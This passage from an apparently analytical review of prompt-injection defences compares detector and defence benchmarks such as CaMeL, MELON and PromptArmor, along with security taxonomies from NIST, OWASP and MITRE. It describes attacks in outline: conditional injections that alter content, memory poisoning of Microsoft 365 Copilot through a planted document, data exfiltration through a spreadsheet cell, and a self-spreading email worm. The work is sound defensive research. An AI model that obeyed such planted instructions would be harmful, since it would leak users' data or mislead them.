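Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard's injection scanner, an existing product, without retraining it. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught when allowed false alarms on 5% of the harmless prompts. DeBERTa is a small language model that they trained as a classifier. The word-frequency model uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt.

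| Test set | LLM Guard | DeBERTa | Word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | 27.4% | 94.5% | 62.5% |
| Harmful requests | 20.6% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Injections, with suspicious-looking harmless prompts | 0.3% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Injections, general benchmark | 33.3% | 29.3% | 15.5% |

DeBERTa caught nearly all the attacks from familiar datasets but less than a third of those in the general injection benchmark. LLM Guard did best on that benchmark and worse on harmful requests. Most definitions don't count a plain request for something harmful as an injection, so LLM Guard's low score on these requests is a failure only if researchers put both kinds of text in one class and expect an injection scanner to find them all.

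The table is weaker evidence about how well detectors transfer from one kind of attack to another. The harmless prompts differ between test sets, so the attacks may not explain all of the variation in results. Akinrele and Gowda didn't train one detector on jailbreaks alone and another on injections alone, which would directly test Willison's warning that a jailbreak detector might miss a malicious email. DeBERTa's 60.0% is also an average of three training runs whose results varied widely (a standard deviation of 37 percentage points).

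LLM Guard caught only one of the 339 attacks (0.3%). At that setting, it also raised false alarms on about 17 harmless prompts, so those prompts scored at least as high as the 338 attacks it missed. The word-frequency model did far better, probably because the attacks in this set share distinctive words. That advantage disappeared on the general benchmark, where the word-frequency model caught only 15.5% of attacks.

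Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high in practice. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 documents, 100 of which contain an attack. A detector that caught a third of the attacks would flag about 33 of them and nearly 5,000 harmless documents, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

Developers can't rely on the advertised false alarm rate either. Akinrele and Gowda set the threshold for 5% false alarms separately on each test set, which requires knowing in advance which prompts are attacks. *prompt guard oss small* uses a threshold that gave at most 1% false alarms on its own validation data, and warns that the rate may differ on other data.

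### Forty attacks and forty variants

Chang and colleagues tested whether defences that stop a benchmark's attacks also stop altered versions. They took all 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and randomly paired each with one of its attacks. A language model then rewrote each case to give the attack three properties:

- It takes effect only under a stated condition.
- It concerns the same topic as the user's task.
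- It tries to change the content of the agent's output or tool calls, but not which actions the agent takes.

For example, an attack might tell an agent to misstate an invoice total, but only if the user asks about payment. The researchers chose these properties because they could add them without changing AgentDojo's environment. The rewriting model produced an acceptable variant on the first attempt in 35 cases and on the second or third in the other five.

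They ran the original cases and the variants on GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, with no added defence and with each of four defences:

- **CaMeL** uses one model to plan actions from the user's request and another to process untrusted data, and checks tool calls against security policies.
- **MELON** compares the agent's behaviour on the user's real task with its behaviour when that task is masked. If the agent does the same thing both times, it may be following an injection.
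- **A DeBERTa detector** classifies text as an attack or not.
- **PromptArmor** uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions.

They also tested SecAlign-70B, a separate model that Meta trained to resist injections. None of the original attacks succeeded in any of the six configurations. The table gives the results for the variants. The counts assume one run per case, and the 95% confidence intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

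| Configuration | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 9–32% | – |
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0–13% | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| MELON | 8 of 40 | 20% | 10–35% | – |
| DeBERTa detector | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3–20% | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| PromptArmor | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3–20% | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| SecAlign-70B | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 9–32% | – |

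The last column contains the three exact figures that Chang and colleagues give in their text. They plot the others on a graph.

The original results alone couldn't show that any defence worked, because the attacks also failed without one. Even zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.

The sample supports the conclusion that the variants were more effective than the originals against the undefended agent. Each variant came from one original, so the results form pairs. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs whose results differ, shows that if there were no real difference, a change at least as large as the one from zero to seven successes would have a probability of about 0.02. The increases for MELON and SecAlign-70B are also significant at the usual 0.05 level. The increases from zero to three with the DeBERTa detector and PromptArmor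 are not (p = 0.25), and neither is CaMeL's single success.

The comparison somewhat favoured the variants. Chang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had resisted every original attack, so the variants could only do as well or better. The rewriting also changed more than the three properties, so the experiment can't show which change made the attacks work.

Forty cases are too few to rank most of the defences. Seven attacks succeeded with no defence and three with PromptArmor, a difference that could be chance whichever cases they were. Only one succeeded against CaMeL, and the comparison with no defence depends on whether that attack also worked without one. The p-value is about 0.03 if it did and 0.07 if it didn't. The difference between MELON's eight successes and CaMeL's one is below the 0.05 threshold in either case, but six configurations allow 15 comparisons, so one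 such result is weak evidence. MELON's eight successes, compared with seven for no defence, are not good evidence that it made the agent more vulnerable.

MELON's result fits the way it works. An attack that triggers only when the user raises a certain subject may do nothing when MELON masks the user's task, so the two runs differ and MELON doesn't flag the attack. Testing this explanation would require attack variants that differ only in their trigger condition.

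The defences differ most clearly in how many tasks the agent completed. PromptArmor and the DeBERTa detector let through the same number of attacks, but the agent completed 36 tasks with PromptArmor and only 16 with the detector. A report that gave only attack success rates would make the two look equally good.

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, which gave stronger evidence for some of the defences.

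| Model | Originals, no defence | Variants, no defence | Variants, CaMeL | Variants, PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

On both models, the reductions with CaMeL and PromptArmor are statistically significant at the 0.05 level, regardless of which cases succeeded. With CaMeL, however, GPT-4o mini completed only 13 tasks under attack, compared with 28 with no defence and 30 with PromptArmor.

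### When attackers can respond to a defence

Chang and colleagues wrote their variants without adjusting them to each defence. Real attackers can keep trying. Meta warns on both Prompt Guard model cards that adaptive attacks may get past the detector.

LLMail-Inject, a public competition, gives some idea of what attackers do when they can adapt to defences. Contestants attacked a simulated email assistant, whose defences included classifiers and a language model judge, and could revise their attacks in response. Damianakis and Psounis labelled a random sample of 4,000 attack templates from the competition's first phase and compared them with the 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks.

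| Class | Benchmark templates | LLMail-Inject templates |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing (disguising the source) | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

A different mix of attacks can change a defence's score a great deal. Suppose 5% of plain attacks and 50% of obfuscated attacks get past a defence. The attacks' overall success rate would be about 7% with the benchmarks' share of obfuscated attacks and about 36% with the competition's share.

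But this is one competition with one kind of target. The contestants may have disguised the source of their text because the target was an email assistant, not because of its defences. Damianakis and Psounis combined results from different scenarios and levels of defence, so their comparison can't separate these explanations. The competition data also contain many near-duplicates, so a few persistent contestants could have influenced the percentages. The percentages describe attempted attacks, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their goal.

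Publicly disclosed attacks on real products show yet another mix of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thirteen from 2024 to 2026 and found structural spoofing in five and obfuscation in only one. Including documented variants raises those counts to six and two. Many of these attacks depended mainly on how the text reached the model or how the data got out. Thirteen incidents are too few to establish a typical mix, but they are a reason not to assume that the competition's mix is realistic.

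### Defences that limit what an agent can do

The wording of an attack matters less if a defence doesn't have to recognise the attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an unpaid invoice, and text in the invoice tells the agent to pay it. A system that allows only reading and replying for this task would block the payment, whether the instruction was in plain English, disguised in code or in a fake system message, and however persuasive it was.

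This protection is weaker against attacks that alter only content. If an instruction in the invoice made the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500, the agent would still only read and reply, so a check on its actions would find nothing wrong. If the user had asked for the payment, the attacker could try to change the account number. Chang and colleagues point out that checking the names and order of tool calls wouldn't catch this, because the agent was supposed to make a payment. A stricter policy could also check where the account number came from.

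Altered content can leak data as well as mislead the user. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line assistant in which the attacker put an instruction in a spreadsheet cell. When the user asked about one customer, the assistant's answer included data from other rows, encoded as control characters. The Mac's Terminal program acted on those characters and sent the data out in a request for a web address. The assistant had only written a reply, so limiting its tools would not have stopped the leak.

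CaMeL's paper is called *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, but Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only attacks on an agent's control flow (the steps it takes) and data flow (where its data can go). The model can still mistake data for instructions.

Attacks had the lowest success rate against CaMeL in Chang and colleagues' experiment, even though all the variants altered only content. One possible reason is that CaMeL's planning model doesn't read untrusted text. An instruction to add a sentence to the reply might never reach the model that determines what the reply should contain, though an instruction to misstate a total could still affect the model that reads the invoice. Another possible reason is that the agent completed only 11 of the 40 tasks, and an attack can't alter an answer that the agent never produces. Counting successful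 attacks only among completed tasks would help to separate these explanations.

Limits on actions also depend on knowing which sources to trust. Chang and colleagues describe another case, in which an attacker hid instructions in a "skill", a file of guidance that the user had installed for the agent. Restrictions on untrusted sources wouldn't have applied to the file, because the user had accepted it as trustworthy.

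### How to word a defence claim

Chang and colleagues recommend that developers state what a defence needs to know about the system, where it intervenes, which categories and combinations of attack they tested, and which they left out. Damianakis and Psounis ask for the share of each class in the test set, and for benchmarks that include adaptive attacks. Developers should also report the number of attempts, the result without the defence, and the defence's effect on ordinary tasks.

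The result without the defence is easy to overlook. CaMeL's 2.5% might suggest that it stopped 97.5% of the attacks, but 33 of the 40 failed with no defence at all. The same result could support either of these claims, though only the narrow one stays within the evidence:

- **Broad claim:** CaMeL stops 97.5% of prompt injections.
- **Narrow claim:** In 40 simulated office tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, one indirect injection succeeded with CaMeL (2.5%, 95% interval 0–13%) and seven succeeded without it. The agent completed 11 of the 40 tasks with CaMeL. All the attacks depended on a condition, concerned the user's topic and tried to alter only content. The test did not include attacks that adapted to CaMeL, changed the agent's memory or came from trusted sources.

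## What happens to a threat model when the official lists disagree?

A team that builds its threat model from one official list can overlook part of an attack, but if it merges several lists, it can count the same attack many times. For instance, an attack that plants a rule in an email assistant's memory is indirect prompt injection in one list and memory poisoning in another, and a third list doesn't cover it. The labels also suggest different attackers and fixes.

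### What the lists sort by

In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by five properties: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its glossary defines all four terms.

OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models. The list mixes methods of attack, such as prompt injection, with weaknesses in a system's design, such as excessive agency (giving a model more tools or access than it needs), and results, such as sensitive information disclosure. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a separate OWASP list from December 2025 covers autonomous agents, with risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents.

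MITRE, a non-profit research organization, runs ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). *Framework Mapping and Comparison* describes ATLAS as a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, similar to the ATT&CK catalogue that MITRE keeps for ordinary company networks. The MLCommons taxonomy is much narrower and sorts single-message jailbreaks by how they work.

| List | Sorts by | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Poisoning | Backdoor |
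|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Five properties of the attack and system | Exploits untrusted input joined to a trusted party's prompt | A user's attempt to get round limits on output | Interference with training | Poisoning that makes a model respond to a trigger |
| OWASP LLM list | A mixture of methods, weaknesses and results | Malicious instructions from any source | A form of injection | Corrupted data or models | No separate entry |
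| OWASP agentic list | What can go wrong when an agent acts | Goal hijacking is the closest entry | No separate entry | Memory and context poisoning | No separate entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | A technique | A form of injection | Under backdoors in an older version | A technique in an older version |
| MLCommons taxonomy | The mechanism of the jailbreak | Outside its scope | Its whole subject | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

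Damianakis and Psounis found that the NIST, MITRE and OWASP lists share little apart from the division between direct and indirect injection.

Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection much as Willison does, since both definitions depend on joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Their definition of a jailbreak is broader than most. It covers any direct attack meant to "circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", and they count both system prompts and safety training as technical restrictions. The cooking assistant that wrote a football report would therefore probably count as both jailbroken and injected.

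The lists can even disagree about whether backdoors are a kind of poisoning or the reverse. Vassilev and colleagues define a backdoor attack as a kind of poisoning. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* gives an older ATLAS technique as "Backdoor ML Model: Poison ML Model", which suggests that MITRE put poisoning under backdoors. A team that looked up "poisoning" in both taxonomies would find a broad category in one and a subcategory in the other.

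### NIST's glossary and its index

A team could also get two answers from the NIST taxonomy alone, because the categories in it don't always match the glossary.

Jailbreaks are one example. The glossary limits them to direct attacks by the user, but Vassilev and colleagues also list jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection. Their index then puts direct prompt injection, but not indirect injection, under "misuse", the heading for attempts to get forbidden output. Someone planning tests from that heading would probably overlook harmful requests hidden in web pages, which benchmarks also tend to omit.

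The glossary also limits poisoning to the training stage. Yet the taxonomy includes "knowledge base poisoning", with PoisonedRAG as the example, under indirect prompt injection. PoisonedRAG's false passages need not contain any instruction, so by the glossary's definitions it is hard to call the attack either poisoning or injection. The placement makes more sense if the attacker's capability decides it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities:

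- **Training data control** allows data poisoning.
- **Query access** allows direct prompt injection and attempts to extract a system prompt or details of the model.
- **Resource control**, meaning control of documents or web pages that the model will read, allows indirect prompt injection.
- **Model control** allows model poisoning and the removal of safety training.

PoisonedRAG needs resource control, as an indirect injection does.

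Identifiers don't settle these questions, because the index and the text of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy don't always match. The index uses NISTAML.018 for "Prompt Injection", but in the text it covers all direct prompting attacks, including jailbreaks of a model that has no system prompt. The index lists NISTAML.037, "Training Data Attacks", under privacy, but the passage it points to is about data poisoning and model poisoning. The text also assigns NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017 to attacks on availability, but neither is in the index. NIST's web page for the taxonomy has noted an error on the first page of the index since June 2025.

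Repetition matters more for a threat model. The generative AI part of the index has 20 entries under its main headings but only 13 different identifiers, because it lists an attack once for each goal the attack can serve. Prompt injection, for example, appears four times. This is reasonable in an index, but a team that copied each entry into a risk register would have seven duplicate risks from this list alone.

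### Three editions of the OWASP list

OWASP's first edition, from 2023, had an entry for training data poisoning, which the 2025 edition broadened to "Data and Model Poisoning" (The Cyber Panel, 2025). The new name also covers direct changes to a model's weights, as in BadEdit. The 2025 edition added vector and embedding weaknesses, a category for systems that search documents for a model. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition puts poisoned retrieval results in that category. PoisonedRAG therefore falls under vector and embedding weaknesses in OWASP's list, but under indirect injection in NIST's.

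According to a guide on DEV Community, the 2025 edition still treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection but gives it a different remedy. Developers have to counter it through the model's training, because safeguards in the system prompt are not enough. A team that saw only the heading might assign jailbreaking and other injections to the same people. The application's developers can edit the system prompt, but often only another company can retrain the model.

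OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026. The ten categories are nearly the same, but every number from three to ten now refers to a different risk (Citadelo, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). LLM06 has had three meanings: sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption (running up huge computing costs) in 2026. If a security review based on the 2025 list recommended "fixing LLM06", a reader using the 2026 list might set a spending limit on an assistant that needed fewer permissions.

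Adding the year doesn't completely solve this, so it is safer to identify a risk by name than by number. Cyber Security News numbers unbounded consumption tenth in the 2026 edition, while Citadelo numbers it sixth, and it also appears sixth in SC Media's summary.

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition, but its meaning has also changed. According to Invicti (2026), the new entry also covers attacks through images and sound, injections that persist in memory, and the damage an agent can do. Respan summarizes the entry as covering instructions from almost anywhere, including retrieved content, tool output and the model's own intermediate reasoning. Developers who checked a product against the 2025 entry may never have tested it for injections that persist in memory, so a claim to have addressed LLM01 under that edition may not hold under the new one.

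OWASP used incident data for the first time in the 2026 edition. It drew on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. The incident data made up 25% of the weight in the ranking, and a community vote counted for more. On incident numbers alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Citadelo reports that OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard on prompt injection and so prevent many attacks.

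The categories could also be part of the explanation. Suppose an email tricks an assistant into revealing a contract. An analyst could file this under prompt injection (the cause), sensitive information disclosure (the result) or excessive agency. If analysts tended to record results rather than causes, injection would look rare even if it caused many of the incidents. Publishing both a cause and a result for each incident would show how much the choice of category affects the counts.

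### The Microsoft 365 Copilot memory case

The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Chang and colleagues describe shows how the lists divide up a single attack. It began with a document that seemed to be about Albert Einstein and contained instructions for the assistant. It then went through these steps:

1. The user asked Copilot to summarize the document.
2. Copilot gave the summary and, following the hidden plan, asked whether the information was helpful.
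3. The user answered. Either a positive or a negative reply met the attacker's condition.
4. Copilot stored the attacker's instruction in its memory.
5. In later conversations, the stored instruction influenced responses that contained the user's secrets.

The user got the summary they had asked for, so nothing obvious went wrong in the first conversation. Chang and colleagues classify the attack's instructions as visible and readable without decoding. They also classify the attack as changing only the content of the assistant's output or tool calls, so a check for unexpected actions might not have caught it.

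Suppose a company has an email assistant that reads mail from outside, searches files, sends messages and keeps notes between conversations. An attacker could send the same kind of document as an attachment. The table shows where the attack would fit in each list, based on the list's categories, and the remedies those categories suggest.

| List | Closest entry | Attacker | What is at risk | Entry point | Suggested remedy |
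|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls a document | Correct answers and private data | The attachment | Filter instructions from outside data and separate permissions |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Prompt injection | Anyone whose content reaches the model | Whatever the assistant can reach | Mail, files, tool output or memory | Assume the model will obey, and limit the damage |
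| OWASP agentic list | Memory and context poisoning | Anyone who can influence what the agent stores | The agent's later behaviour | The saved note | Control what enters memory and how the agent reuses it |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection, with other techniques for later steps | Someone carrying out a sequence of steps | Depends on the attacker's aim | The attachment | Interrupt one of the steps |
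| MLCommons taxonomy | None | – | – | – | – |

### What a team would miss with one list

A team that used only the NIST taxonomy would correctly identify the attacker and the attachment. It might then delete the attachment and think the problem was solved, although the rule would still be in the assistant's memory. Vassilev and colleagues mention that agents may have memory, but their index has no entry for attacks on it. Their four capabilities also describe what an attacker can control directly. Here the attacker controls only a document and uses it to get the assistant to write to its own memory. A list of the attacker's starting capabilities would therefore leave out the ability to change that memory, which causes the lasting damage.

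With OWASP's 2026 list, the team would probably consider memory, because the injection entry now includes it. The advice to limit what an assistant can do is sound, but teams could apply it too narrowly. Citadelo's example is a tool that summarizes email and has permission to send it. An attacker who got control of the model could send messages, perhaps from any user's account and without anyone confirming them. Removing the permission to send would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop a stored rule from changing the next summary.

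Requiring a person to approve important actions leaves a similar gap. Citadelo's checklist requires approval for sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions, but not for saving a note, which sounds harmless. In the Copilot case, the user answered a question just before the assistant saved the rule, but they were commenting on a summary of a document about Einstein and had no reason to think their answer would change the assistant's memory. An approval screen would therefore have to show the exact text to be saved.

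The agentic list has the best name for the stored rule, but a team that uses it could focus on memory and neglect attacks that finish in one conversation. In one of Vassilev and colleagues' examples, a malicious email tells an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. This attack can spread like a computer worm without storing anything in any assistant's memory.

ATLAS would help the team describe the attack as a series of steps and compare it with other incidents. But it is a catalogue of techniques, so the team would still have to work out which steps are likely in their own system and which staff should deal with each one.

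A team that relied on the MLCommons taxonomy would miss the attack. The assistant is supposed to summarize emails, accept feedback and save notes, so a model that resisted every jailbreak in the benchmark could still store the rule. This limits the taxonomy's use for email assistants but isn't a mistake in it.

### What a team would count twice

Merging the lists would fill most of these gaps, but the same attack could then have six rows in the team's risk register:

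- Indirect prompt injection, from NIST
- LLM Prompt Injection, from ATLAS
- Prompt injection, from OWASP's LLM list
- Excessive agency, from the same OWASP list
- Sensitive information disclosure, from the same OWASP list
- Memory and context poisoning, from OWASP's agentic list

Suppose the team thinks this attack has a 10% chance of succeeding in the next year and gives each row that probability. If it then treated the rows as independent risks, the chance of at least one success would be:

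1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

The estimate has risen from 10% to 47%, although the company still faces only one attack. The repetition could also distort spending, because a risk with six rows looks more urgent than a risk with one. Attacks on agents are likely to have more rows because more of the lists cover them.

Deleting rows with similar names would cause other errors. The three kinds of prompt injection are mostly duplicates if the team is considering only injections that arrive through outside content. But if the team deleted "memory poisoning" as a duplicate of "data poisoning", it might check the model's training data and never look at the assistant's notes.

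Some repetition is useful because excessive agency and prompt injection are different faults, even when they contribute to the same incident, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. The team could keep both rows for planning repairs, as long as it counts the attack once when estimating its probability.

### Who is the attacker, and who has to fix the fault?

In NIST's taxonomy, the attacker is the main user in a direct prompting attack and a third party in an indirect injection, so for direct attacks Vassilev and colleagues suggest monitoring users, verifying their identity and banning those who seem malicious. In the Copilot case, a log might show the user replying and the assistant saving a harmful rule immediately afterwards. An investigator who classified this as a direct attack could ban the user, who was its target.

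Whether users are a threat to an email assistant depends on its permissions. If it can read only the user's own mail, a user who tricks it into revealing that mail gains little. If it searches with an account that can open everyone's mail, the user could ask for the chief executive's messages. Someone building a threat model from the NIST list would probably record this as a direct attack on privacy, and someone using the OWASP list would probably record it as excessive agency or disclosure. Citadelo recommends running the assistant with the user's own permissions, which would prevent the attack whichever label is used.

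Chang and colleagues also describe an attacker inside the organization, who sends the same malicious instruction an outsider might send to an email system that trusts internal messages. Defences that restrict only outside mail would let it through. The email worm combines both cases. Its first message comes from a stranger, but the copies come from the victim's account, so the victim's colleagues would receive them as trusted mail.

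Poisoning adds suppliers of data and models to the possible attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe how someone could buy a web domain that a training dataset links to and replace the original pages. The dataset's publisher can defend against this by publishing a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of the data for developers to check their downloads against. The check wouldn't protect an email assistant whose developer trained it on customers' old messages. A malicious email would pass because it hadn't changed since the attacker sent it. The same email could work as an injection when it arrived and as poisoned training data months later.

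The lists don't always make clear who should repair a fault, partly because several organizations may share the work. For the stored rule, the model's developer could train the model to be less likely to follow instructions in documents. The assistant's developer could control what the assistant saves and record where each note came from. The company using the assistant could decide which senders to trust and delete notes after an incident. Microsoft controls much of this for Copilot, but a small company that builds an assistant on someone else's model controls only part of it. If the small company's threat model lists only "prompt injection", the company might wait for a better model when it could already restrict the assistant's memory.

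### What the lists are for

It may be unfair to expect any of these lists to be a complete threat model. OWASP says its project aims to identify, document and raise awareness of the most critical risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) adds that the Top 10 is meant to help developers and security staff set priorities. A short list with some overlap can serve both purposes. Although OWASP's 2026 edition has grown from 46 pages to 122, its ten headings still fit on one page, and developers who would never read a long taxonomy may read those.

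NIST calls its guidelines voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues call their terminology a starting point and say they deliberately left out how organizations should make decisions about the risks. ATLAS gives investigators a common vocabulary for recording what attackers did, so it needs to list techniques but not rank them.

The publishers also provide mappings between lists. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and frameworks from NIST. A company that has already chosen its security controls can use it to see which AI risks they address. But different attacks can share a control. Limiting permissions, for example, helps against both a malicious email and a user who asks for someone else's mail, so a team can't use shared controls to decide which rows of its register to merge.

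The number of frameworks is also a poor guide to which definitions the mappings cover. NIST publishes several frameworks, so a mapping to "NIST" may not include its attack taxonomy. In *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, Guilherme Junior described an earlier version of the project with three OWASP lists and 20 frameworks. The 20 included ATLAS, but not the attack taxonomies from NIST and MLCommons. The 2026 Top 10 has its own appendix of mappings, and Cyber Security News doesn't name NIST's attack taxonomy among the frameworks in it. A team connecting OWASP's "prompt injection" to NIST's "indirect prompt injection" might have to do it by hand.

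Even a direct mapping between attacks can be hard to reverse. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* links OWASP's prompt injection entry to two ATLAS techniques, LLM Prompt Injection and Craft Adversarial Data. Craft Adversarial Data is a way of preparing an attack, and attackers also use it against systems without prompts, such as image classifiers. Someone who followed the link from Craft Adversarial Data back to OWASP could wrongly conclude that they were dealing with a prompt injection.

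Mappings also need edition numbers. A link to LLM06 that was correct in 2025 now leads to the wrong risk, which is easy to notice because the headings differ. A link to LLM01 still leads to "prompt injection", but the term now has a broader meaning. Because the name is the same, a team could miss the change and leave an email assistant's memory untested.

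## What must a taxonomy have to support comparison?

A taxonomy supports comparison if different people give the same attack the same labels, and if readers can translate those labels into the terms of other taxonomies. It needs separate fields for separate properties, such as where the attack enters and what the attacker wants, so that it can label attacks that combine several methods. It also needs written rules for hard cases, and evidence that people who didn't write the rules can apply them. Three detailed proposals from 2026 each meet some but not all of these conditions.

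### What older taxonomies asked for

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions* (1997) introduced the concept of a "dimension" and sorted intrusions along two of them, technique and result. The scheme took the viewpoint of a system's owner so that people other than developers and vendors could use it, for instance in incident reports and statistics. Separate dimensions suit attacks on language models well. If one attacker steals a file through an email and another by typing a request, the result is the same and only the technique differs.

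Howard and Longstaff developed a common language for security incidents so that organizations could gather, exchange and compare information. They chose a minimum set of high-level terms and a structure that relates them, rather than writing a full dictionary. This approach also suits attacks on language models, because names for particular techniques change much faster than general terms such as "attacker".

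Information systems researchers have a step-by-step method for building taxonomies. Montgomery (2025) used it in *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* to organize good practices for software teams' work-tracking tools. The researcher first chooses a "meta-characteristic", the general property from which all the others should follow, and decides what will count as finished. The researcher then groups examples by shared characteristics and arranges those characteristics into dimensions. Liao and colleagues' four categories would probably fail at the first step because each is based on a different feature of an attack.

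Traditionally, a taxonomy's categories should be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that every item fits exactly one. This requirement suits these attacks badly because a single attack can combine techniques. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer put a destructive command in a PDF and got Claude, which was operating a computer, to run it. The command was encoded, and the text falsely claimed that the computer was a test environment. If "obfuscation" and "false scenario" were exclusive categories, an annotator could record only one of them.

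### Three sets of rules from 2026

Damianakis and Psounis label pieces of text instead of whole attacks, and each piece normally belongs to only one of their six classes, though obfuscation can share a piece with another. They would add a seventh class only if it met four conditions:

- It works by changing a part of the text that no existing class covers.
- It can't be a technique within an existing class.
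- It appears in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
- It needs a different kind of defence from the existing classes.

A forged record of the model's own reasoning counts as structural spoofing because it imitates a trusted part of the conversation, though it might look like a new class of attack.

The third condition keeps out one-off inventions but causes some delay. The fourth is harder to justify, because a new attack with no known defence could not have its own class, even though it might need a name more urgently than any other. Damianakis and Psounis would also merge two classes if every technique in one could be expressed in the other, or if models turned out to handle both in a single decision. The second case is hard to check, because the six decisions behind the classes are a simplified account of how models behave, not of how they are built.

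Chang and colleagues use two tests for admitting a property. It must capture something that no other property fully expresses, and changing its value must change what a defence has to observe, where it has to act or what it has to assume. Whether an attack alters an agent's memory passes both tests, because deleting the attacker's document would not delete a rule the agent had stored in memory. Whether the stolen file is an invoice or a salary list would normally fail the second test. None of the nine properties records the attacker's final goal, which many companies want to know, so a theft and a fraud could get identical labels.

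*Talk is (Not) Cheap* comes closest to meeting the traditional requirement. Its 24 cells are meant to be mutually exclusive and to cover every attack in its collection. It settles hard cases with tie-breaking rules, such as one separating harmful text from harmful actions. The paper acknowledges that some attacks span several cells and that choosing one loses detail.

All three proposals tie their categories to defences, which is useful to defenders but means the categories can go out of date when defences change. If a new defence stopped hidden and visible instructions equally well, visibility might no longer pass Chang and colleagues' second test, but researchers would still need the label to read older results.

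### How well do two people agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two people give the same label. It can look high by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Damianakis and Psounis' data show why the correction matters. A language model and a human annotator agreed on 99.7% of 300 texts about whether the text contained instruction manipulation. But the model said yes to 293 of them and the person to 294, so they would have agreed on about 95.8% even if they had assigned those labels at random:

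κ = (0.9967 − 0.9576) / (1 − 0.9576) ≈ 0.92

For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, two experts independently labelled 115 attacks. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each classified the same set of 200 attacks.

| Comparison | Target (4 rows) | Cell (24) | Most specific category (507) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93.9% | 86.1%, κ = 0.84 | 70.4%, κ = 0.70 |
| Two models | 94.5% | 80.5% | 63.0% |

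The experts' figure for targets comes from the seven attacks they put in different rows. Kappa for the most specific categories is almost the same as the raw agreement, because two people choosing among 507 categories would rarely agree by chance.

Most of the models' disagreements were about technique. Of the 39 attacks they put in different cells, they assigned the same target to 28. They most often confused persuasion with obfuscation.

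The experts agreed on 86.1% of the attacks overall, but less often in some categories. They chose different cells for six of the 15 attacks sampled from information disclosure and four of the 15 from service disruption, compared with only six of the other 85. A study that compared rates of information theft would therefore use much less reliable labels than the overall figure suggests.

The experts also seem to have started from labels that a model had proposed. One accepted 92% of them and the other 72%, mostly because the stricter expert wanted a more specific category. Their agreement might have been lower if they had started with a blank form. Agreement between the two models is even weaker evidence, since both received the same instructions and could have made the same mistakes.

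### Why one annotator is not enough

When an attack can have several labels, researchers often use the F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of assigned labels that match the reference, with recall, the share of reference labels that the annotator found.

Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label their attacks. The paper's first author then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. The model assigned 800 class labels and the author 776, and their published agreement figures imply that 767 matched:

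- Precision = 767 / 800 ≈ 0.96
- Recall = 767 / 776 ≈ 0.99
- F1 = 2 × 767 / (800 + 776) ≈ 0.97

For the 34 narrower techniques, F1 was 0.92, but the two sets of techniques were identical for only 56% of the texts. F1 is higher because it gives credit for partial matches. If a text has five techniques and the model finds four, the score is still high, but anyone searching for that exact combination would miss the text.

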